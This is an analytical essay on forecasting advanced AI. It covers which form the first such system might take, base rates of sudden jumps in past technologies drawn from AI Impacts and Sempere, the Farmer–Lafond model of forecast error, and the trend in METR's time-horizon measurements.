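| Expected form | Needs enormous computing power | Learns its skills from data | Gets broad knowledge from text | One system does most tasks |
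|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | No | No | No | Yes |
| Self-rewriting program | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Yes | No, copies a brain | No | Yes |
| Many services | Yes, in development | Yes | Partly | No |
| Scaled-up machine learning | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Leading systems in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Heavy use of computing power was the easiest feature to predict, because people with quite different theories agreed on it. Those who expected brain emulation thought copying a brain would require it, and Christiano thought learning would. Because that much computing is expensive, few groups could build such a system. Believers in seed AI also expected few builders, but because they thought the first team to succeed would get far ahead of everyone else. When rival theories imply the same feature for different reasons, a forecaster can trust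 that prediction without knowing which theory is right.

Hardly anyone foresaw how much a system could learn from text. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) arranged the mind in five levels, with code at the bottom, then the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. GPT-3 learned from text alone, without the senses, and developers added images to language models later. Drexler came nearer when he wrote that a translation system could benefit from unlimited text and from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but he expected the system to use that knowledge only for translating.

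The uneven abilities that Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" were also a surprise. An emulation would have a human's strengths and weaknesses, and a program approaching "human-equivalent" reasoning sounds as though it will reach human level in everything at about the same time. In Drexler's picture some services could run ahead of others, but few people expected such gaps inside a single model. In November 2026, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos.

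### Whether advanced AI will descend from current models

The answer depends partly on what counts as a descendant of current models. One workable test is whether most of the system's knowledge still comes from pre-training on a large body of data. A current model with a new learning method added would pass this test, but a brain emulation would not.

Without a test like this, both sides can claim almost any result. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's view that the first AI to transform the world would come from discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from giving GPT-3 more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), much as the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging an aeroplane that had failed. GPT-6 is more than an enlarged GPT-3, because developers have since added extensive reinforcement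 learning, tools and much better data. But these were many separate improvements to the same basic design, and no single one looks like the discovery Yudkowsky described. He could say he was right that greater size would not be enough, and Christiano could say he was right not to expect a single breakthrough.

The first reason to expect a descendant of today's AI systems is that they have no serious rival. Schons guesses that the first emulation of a human brain could come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if a convincing emulation of a much smaller brain succeeds first, and he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten this much, since the slowest steps involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. For emulation to come first, the current approach would probably have to stall for more than twenty years. Other rivals may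 exist as undeveloped ideas, but they would have to overtake an approach that already has most of the money, chips and researchers, as well as AI models to help with the work.

Someone who expects advanced AI soon should be more confident about its form than someone who expects it late, because the leading approach has less time to change. By a loose count, the field has changed its leading approach about three times in seventy years, a rate of roughly 4% a year. Suppose the chance is 5% a year that something not built on pre-training takes over for good. Systems built on pre-training would then have a 90% chance of still leading at the end of 2028, 77% at the end of 2031 and 38% at the end of 2045. Faster research weakens the link between early arrival and confidence about form. If AI doubled the pace at which new ideas appear, the chance for 2031 would fall from 77% to 60%.

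The main argument on the other side is that current models do not learn on the job, because developers normally freeze a model once training ends. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but it doesn't build up skill as a new employee does. Patel has argued for a year and a half that this limits how useful models are, and he thinks they are still worse than people at almost everything. He also points out that people master an unfamiliar video game far faster than AI does. These weaknesses matter because much of what makes an experienced employee valuable is knowledge of one workplace, such as which clients prefer a phone call and which reports go unread. They would matter less if every job resembled a mathematics problem, with a clear statement and an answer that a computer can check.

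One reply is that individual copies don't need to learn if their developer does. Drexler used the example of self-driving cars, where a central system can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and then upgrade every car. Similarly, if 10,000 copies of an agent each spend a day on a kind of task, the next version could train on 10,000 days of experience. This should work well for skills that many customers need. It helps less with knowing that a particular client wants a phone call, because that knowledge is private, nobody else needs it and no checker can score it.

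Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 despite the weaknesses he describes, because AI research offers many measures that a model can try to improve, such as how well a network predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new game. AI might become excellent at this one kind of work and then find the learning methods that current models lack. Improvements in AI also tend to spread beyond their original task. Researchers first used the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and developers first tried out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

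Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's earlier essay, objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing the measure, because somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score that a system cannot raise by cheating. Patel answered that general measures already exist and that ordinary machine-learning researchers can do the necessary data work. He and a Princeton student compared data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text, neither of which requires experts from other fields.

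His answer is more convincing for pre-training than for learning a job. The study shows that people can improve a model's text prediction without knowing law or medicine, but not that better text prediction will enable a model to learn a particular job. How quickly a model learns unfamiliar games is a more relevant measure because it tests the missing ability directly, though learning a game is still very different from spending a year working in an office.

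Even if learning on the job is essential, the first advanced AI could still be a descendant of today's models. Developers might add the new method to a pre-trained model, as they did with reinforcement learning. The first advanced AI would be a different kind of system only if the new method made pre-training unnecessary, for instance by letting a system learn from a few years of experience as a child does. Patel's argument and the objections to it are mainly evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, and much weaker evidence about what kind of system it will be.

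### How likely a detailed description is

Scenarios usually predict several features at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these an 80% chance of being true of the first advanced AI:

- Pre-training supplies most of its knowledge.
- Reinforcement learning supplies much of its skill.
- It works as many copies of one model.
- One of today's five largest developers runs it.
- It runs in data centres that companies have already built or begun to build.

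A description can be unlikely even when each of its features is likely. If the five features are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%.

These features are not independent. A method that made pre-training unnecessary might also come from a new company and need different hardware. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the current approach continues and a 20% chance that a new one replaces it. If the current approach continues, each feature has a 95% chance of holding, and if it is replaced, each has a 20% chance. Each feature still has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance that all five hold is now 62% (0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵).

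The full range is even wider, from zero to 80%. The chance of all five features holding would be 80% if they always held or failed together. It would be zero if their failures never overlapped, because five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, so one feature would always fail. Someone who knows only the five separate probabilities therefore knows very little about how likely the whole scenario is.

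Correlation makes it more likely that all five features hold, but also that most of them fail. The chance that at most one holds is about 1 in 150 if the features are independent and about 1 in 7 in the correlated example. Correlation also means that if one feature fails, the forecaster should become less confident in the others. Suppose pre-training turns out not to supply most of the system's knowledge. The chance that a new approach has taken over then rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of each remaining feature falls from 80% to 35%. If the features were independent, each remaining feature's chance would stay at 80%.

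In 2016, Christiano made a related calculation about the value of knowing an AI system's details in advance. If people prepare only for the most likely form, and it has a 33% chance of being the one that arrives, knowing the form for certain would raise the chance that their work suits the system from 33% to 100%. That could at most triple the value of the preparation. If the chance is already 62%, knowing would multiply the value by at most 1.6. The true gain is usually smaller, since work on one form often helps with another.

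### How form affects notice

Some forms of AI would be hard to hide, and brain emulation would give the longest notice because researchers would almost certainly emulate a mouse before a person. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that, at a given price and level of detail, enough computing power to emulate a mouse brain would be available 11 to 19 years before enough to emulate a human one. Schons expects a similar gap for a different reason, with a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. He cites an earlier estimate that just imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

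Scaling up current models also leaves physical traces. A large data centre needs land, building permits, many chips, and a grid connection or its own power plant, so outsiders can often learn of it years before it opens. Forecasters can use this to put a rough upper limit on the training compute a company will have in, say, 2028. They can't use it to determine what the company will run there, or what an internal model can already do.

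If AI improves by taking over AI research task by task, the sign to watch is how much of that research AI is doing. Drexler called this automation a leading indicator of faster technological progress. METR's October assessment of Anthropic measured something close to it, but people outside the company can see little of the work.

A new algorithm may appear with almost no warning, because it can fit on a few pages and a company can test it on a small model without telling anyone. Publication helps only if readers understand what the algorithm could lead to. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, three years before GPT-3, but they presented it as a better way to translate, and few officials would have had any reason to read about it.

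A new algorithm that suits existing hardware would give the least warning, because the data centres would already be built. For example, if someone found a good way for models to keep learning while in use, a company could try it in the data centres that train and run its older models. Researchers dispute whether a single idea could make AI suddenly much more capable.

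## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

If other technologies have often jumped ahead of their earlier trends, planners would have reason to prepare for a jump in AI, even without knowing whether a single idea could transform the field or what else might cause one. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, collected examples of such jumps between 2015 and 2020. At one point it offered between $50 and $500 for each strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

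### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team gathered about ninety suggestions and looked for metrics, meaning quantities with enough historical data to plot. One invention can have many metrics. Those for the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, include the weight of cotton that one worker could clean in a day and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton.

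For each new record, the team worked out the earlier trend from the data up to that point. It usually assumed either a straight line, in which a technology gains the same amount every year, or exponential growth, in which it gains the same percentage. In doubtful cases it leaned towards exponential growth. The team then calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the old rate and subtracted the years that had passed. In AI Impacts' example, a measure rising by 2 units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

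AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it was worth at least a hundred. It also called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

The power of explosives illustrates the calculation. It is usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT would equal the power of one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 around the year 800, and hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the atomic bomb, scored about 1.8 in 1942. "Fat Man", the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500.

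- Between 800 and 1942, power rose by a factor of 3.6 (1.8 ÷ 0.5) in 1,142 years. That is growth of ln 3.6 ÷ 1,142, or about 0.112% a year.
- Between 1942 and 1945, it rose by a factor of 2,500 (4,500 ÷ 1.8).
- At the old rate, a 2,500-fold rise would take ln 2,500 ÷ 0.00112, or about 7,000 years. Subtracting the three years that passed makes almost no difference.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The figure depends heavily on the assumed trend, though the jump is enormous under each trend considered here. Conventional explosives improved by about 20% in the century before 1945, and at that rate the jump equals 4,300 years. A straight line from gunpowder gives about four million years.

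The jump from nuclear weapons may disappear if the metric is cost. AI Impacts estimates that a bomb like Fat Man cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT cost roughly $10,000 a ton, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950.

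### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps. It gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
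| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
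| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32%). These jumps occurred at an average rate of one per trend every thousand years, but they supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps, and only five of those were robust.

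Several famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not, because deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly and doctors had an earlier drug nicknamed the "magic bullet". The team also found no robust jump from the printing press, because the team's records of early book production were too sparse and uneven.

### What the large jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, including doubtful ones, in the 16 trends of this kind, and 0.7 per trend in the other 22. A builder can push one feature far beyond its trend by sacrificing others. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern*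 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that measures of value should be smoother. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Makers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price. The argument assumes that makers know about the gain in advance. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that a bomb was already worth building by then. Such a late discovery leaves no time for spending to build up gradually.

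Some jumps happened when a fast-improving technology first became able to compete. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. Planes became much faster over the next 16 years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber crossed at an average of 106 knots (122 miles an hour), about four times the liners' record.

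The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. Because it flies most of the way without power, it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. People who followed the speed and range of planes and rockets could have had years of warning before both jumps, but anyone who watched only Atlantic crossings would have had none. AI could produce similar surprises in jobs where an agent is useless until it makes almost no mistakes.

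A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason not to assume the old rate will return after a jump.

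*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes what usually happens around a major advance, whether or not it caused a jump. The first version tends to be almost useless. The 1858 telegraph took about 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within weeks, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Improvement then comes quickly. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Progress has usually sped up before the advance as well, and experts often disagree about what will work right up until the advance happens.

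If AI follows these patterns, the first version of a dangerous ability would be weak and would serve as a warning, but people would have little time to respond. The rapid rise in FrontierMath scores fits the pattern well. The atomic bomb is the main exception, because its makers worked in secret with very scarce material and had to solve most of the practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa thinks a huge government AI project could likewise produce a first version that is already dangerous. He hasn't tested the patterns systematically, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

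### Sempere's count of 50 technologies

AI Impacts' cases came from people who were looking for dramatic examples. The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a more ordinary sample, so for *A prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read briefly about each and judged whether it had advanced in a sudden jump. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps (24% of the list) as big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

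This figure and AI Impacts' 32% look close but measure different things. AI Impacts started with suspected jumps, dropped the unpromising ones and applied a strict test to the rest. Sempere did not select for suspected jumps, but he applied a looser test and didn't require data. He guessed that a third of his 12 would pass the stricter test, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%).

A reply from someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation allows a rough check. The two lists had eight cases in common, and Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. If three in seven of Sempere's 12 would meet the AI Impacts standard, about 5 of his 50 technologies (10%) had such a jump. By this stricter standard, the rate is about 32% among trends already suspected of having jumps and 8 to 10% among technologies in general.

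The two counts also treat a technology's first appearance differently. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) lists the Wright brothers' work as a big jump. AI Impacts examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. Both can be right, because AI Impacts leaves out first appearances, which would be infinitely many years of progress by its method.

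For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point. If there is to be one, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at perhaps 2%. Together, these estimates imply about a 3% chance of a jump in any given five-year period early on. He admitted that he had reached these numbers by intuition.

### Whether the rates apply to AI

AI Impacts calls its rate a loose upper bound, because the team went looking for jumps. But Grace had expected jumps to be rarer, and changed her mind partly because the team found many where it had not been looking for them.

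Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing metrics and curves. The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13 if ship growth was already accelerating, as the Royal Navy's records suggest. The 1858 telegraph was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that the team expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. Readers of Sempere's post argued similarly over GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as the largest model of a few months before, but whose accuracy at predicting text was close to the expected curve.

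Sparse early data can produce false jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* lists Columbus's second voyage as a jump of 1,465 years, only because it was much quicker than his first. The robustness test removes cases like this. But a short record can also make a real jump hard to detect. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in neural networks, and found no jump of more than ten years.

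The biggest problem with these counts is that they measure a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals, so a slow technology can qualify with a small improvement and it is almost impossible for a fast one to qualify at all. Explosives had been improving by 0.112% a year, so a 12% improvement equalled a century of progress. A measure that doubles every year would have to increase by a factor of more than 10^30 to make a jump of the same size.

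In 2020 a reader of Sempere's post calculated how large a jump it would have been if the United States had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. The computing power used for the largest training runs was growing so quickly that this ten-thousandfold increase would have counted as a jump of just under four years. AI Impacts wouldn't have classed that as even a moderate jump. AI planners need to know how often progress jumps by one to five years, and neither count measured that.

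A base rate is the share of similar cases in which something happened, but people can disagree about which cases are similar. This is the *reference-class problem*. If AI is like computer chess, where a result four years ahead of the trend stands out, jumps should be small. If it is like nuclear physics, a new discovery could cause a very large jump. If it is like shipbuilding, one rich developer could get far ahead by building something much bigger.

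Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future are mostly disagreements about the history of technology and depend less on technical knowledge than people suppose. They give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s used the growth of coal mining as his model and concluded that the pace of technological progress would approach infinity by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used microchips as his model and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s.

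A forecaster who is unsure which class AI belongs to can give each class a weight. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AI behaves like computer chess, with a 1% chance each year of a jump equal to three years of usual progress, and a 30% chance that it belongs with technologies where the yearly chance is 10%. The overall chance is then 3.7% a year (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%). Most of that comes from the second class, so the forecaster should spend more time on whether AI belongs there than on refining the 1%.

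In a review published in 2018 and last updated in May 2020, AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument it had seen that a large jump in progress near human-level AI was more likely than the "extremely low" rate for all technologies would suggest, though it considered the question open. Its usual reply was that the supposedly special feature of AI is common in other technologies, which rarely make such jumps. For example, a company can quickly run many copies of a powerful AI system, but the maker of any software can do the same, and each copy usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse.

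This reply depends on how good its base rate is. AI Impacts cited about five verified jumps of more than ten years, while the finished count has 15 events with robust jumps of that size. If the historical record excludes first appearances and can hardly detect jumps in fast-moving fields, it is weak evidence that AI won't jump. The group's view also leaves room for a fast but continuous takeoff, since it doesn't strictly count a feedback loop as a jump. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is also a change of rate, so someone who looked only for jumps could miss it.

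Another of Sempere's readers objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight people can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including a pandemic. The reader saw little use in a few specialists watching a number rise if nobody else knew what it meant, and suggested asking whether progress was sudden for the people who had to react to it. European ships, for example, had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs had no chance to follow that trend.

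### Jumps and surprises

A technology can surprise experts without any jump in a measured trend, and two examples come up often in debates over AI. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases the particles that set off the next.

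The third story is about Enrico Fermi, who called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" early in 1939, just after physicists learned of fission. When a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent, according to Szilard. Fermi's own team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Yudkowsky has used these cases to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not foresee it.

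| Event | Jump in a measured trend | Surprise to experts |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | No, it was slow and short | Yes, Wilbur Wright had expected a wait of fifty years |
| First nuclear chain reaction, 1942 | No, it produced about half a watt | To some, though Szilard had expected it |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years | Little, since several teams were competing for a prize |
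| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 years | Partly, since some of its builders expected it to fail |
| Superconductor, 1987 | 140 years | Yes, theory had seemed to rule out such temperatures |

The nuclear cases also involve a physical threshold, which people often confuse with the jump in explosive power. Little happens in a pile of uranium until it reaches a critical size, and then the reaction sustains itself. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are usually about this threshold. The threshold explains very little of the jump in explosive power. Even if bombs had improved steadily from the discovery of fission in 1938 until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The jump was large mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

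As Fermi's team built the pile layer by layer, they measured the neutrons it gave off and could calculate roughly when it would become self-sustaining, so reaching that threshold did not surprise him. Less than four years earlier, he had given a chain reaction a one in ten chance.

Rutherford's remark is the best evidence of the three that experts can be wrong, because he was the leading authority and spoke in public. But he was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms, and he was right that these used far more energy than they produced. Wright made his remark in private after a disappointing season of glider tests, and reported it from memory seven years later. Fermi's estimate may not have been a mistake, since he gave the chain reaction a 10% chance.

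All three stories are famous because of what happened next. Suppose experts say that each of 1,000 inventions is fifty years away, and 20 of them arrive within five years. People could then tell 20 stories as striking as Wright's, although the experts were right about the next five years in 98% of cases. One could also collect opposite stories to make experts look too optimistic, beginning with Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. A single true story shows that a person can be about to succeed without knowing it, but estimating how often this happens would require a list that includes the forgotten forecasts.

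Korzekwa comes closer to such an estimate, since he found serious disagreement among experts nearly every time he looked closely at a major advance. But all his cases eventually succeeded. Experts may have disagreed just as much about projects that failed. If so, disagreement among AI researchers is weak evidence of how near advanced AI is.

Who gets surprised also depends on what insiders publish. Physicists announced the discovery of fission in early 1939, and any government could read about it. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed to withhold further results, so outsiders could no longer follow the work over the five years it took to produce a bomb.

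## Extending measured trends and computing the error

The record of other technologies shows how often progress jumps, but a forecaster can also measure how fast AI itself has been improving and assume that the trend will continue. Turning the trend into a date requires a measure of progress, its rate of growth and a level that counts as arrival. If a score of 10 doubles every six months, it will reach 80 after three doublings, or 18 months. Estimating how far wrong that date could be is harder, and one of the best-tested methods comes from research on what ordinary products cost.

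### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the yearly cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They modelled each cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. On a logarithmic scale, a steady percentage fall is a straight line. Shocks in the model carry over from year to year, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

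To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and continue it from today's cost. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error *t* years ahead is roughly

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, *t*, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one independent shock with variance K², so the variances sum to *t* × K² over *t* years. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly.

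The second term, *t²/m*, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to time, so an error of one percentage point a year becomes about ten points after ten years. Multiplying an error by t multiplies its variance by t², which gives t² × K²/m.

| Years ahead | Future shocks (t) | Wrong drift, 5 years of changes (t²/5) | Typical error, 5 years of changes | Typical error, 20 years of changes |
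|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 K | 2.5 K |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 K | 6.3 K |

The typical error is the square root of the total. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts the drift matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to time. With little data, *K* itself is uncertain, which multiplies the squared error by (m−1)/(m−3). This doubles the squared error for five years of changes but adds only 12% for twenty.

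Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past year, using six years of data at a time. They made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so the shocks were not independent. The model fitted well once it allowed for this.

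Their forecast for solar panels shows how much the correction matters. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt, and over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. Extending that trend to 2030 gives about $0.15 per watt. If shocks were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, and panels would have about a 1% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. With correlated shocks, the standard deviation is 1.03 and the chance is 5%.

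The test uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which technologies to leave out.

AI is also improving far faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. The fastest of those, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Technologies in the data that improved faster had larger shocks, so error bars for AI should probably be wider than any that Farmer and Lafond tested.

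Checking one trend against another gives only limited protection against error. Some forecasters predict cost from the total number of units ever made (Wright's law) instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that when one missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

### How METR measures time horizons

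The AI trend that forecasters most often extend is METR's time horizon. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, on each task and combines the times of those who succeed. A model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

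METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

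A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

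### A change of pace matters more than noise

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about one hour. For AI to manage a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times, since 2^7.4 is about 167.

METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 7.4 doublings would take 52 months and end in mid-2029. At four months per doubling, they would take 30 months and end in the second half of 2027.

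Uncertainty in the starting point matters much less than choosing the wrong pace, which moves the date by nearly two years. METR later estimated the horizon of that model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106. Both ends of the interval are less than one doubling from the estimate, so starting from either end would shift the date by about six months at the slow pace and less at the fast one.

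Farmer and Lafond's formula would have made this look very unlikely. Suppose the yearly shocks to the time horizon had a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the forecaster had six years of data. Two and a half years ahead, the old trend predicts 4.3 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2.5 + 2.5²/6), or 0.94. A four-month pace would produce 7.5 doublings, which is 3.4 standard deviations above the forecast. Doubling the squared error to allow for correlated shocks reduces the gap to 2.4 standard deviations. Because the formula assumes that the drift never changes, it treats a lasting change of pace as a series of improbable shocks. Farmer and Lafond's data included such changes, and the forecasts still held up on average across 53 technologies, but a forecast for any one technology could be badly wrong.

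In summer 2025 it was still hard to tell which pace was right. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought a horizon of eight hours by August was possible, but GPT-5 fell well short, so he judged progress that year to be somewhat faster than usual but not dramatically so.

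METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, re-estimated the horizons with more tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The pace is faster in newer data. But part of the speed-up since 2023 came from changing the tasks, which cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The first row barely changes because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

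Even people who followed these numbers closely gave the new pace too little weight. The old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra was unsure whether the faster pace was real, so in January she forecast 24 hours, only a little more. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

METR's November 2026 update is closer to the four-month trend than to the seven-month one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. For that date, twenty months after March 2025, the seven-month trend predicted a horizon of about 7 hours and the four-month trend about 32. At the current pace, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027.

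### Why the measurement is getting harder

The same update warned that AI's abilities were becoming harder to measure. One cause is that too few tasks are hard enough. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the horizon becomes a guess about longer tasks that nobody has tested. Cotra reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. By May, METR was labelling every horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

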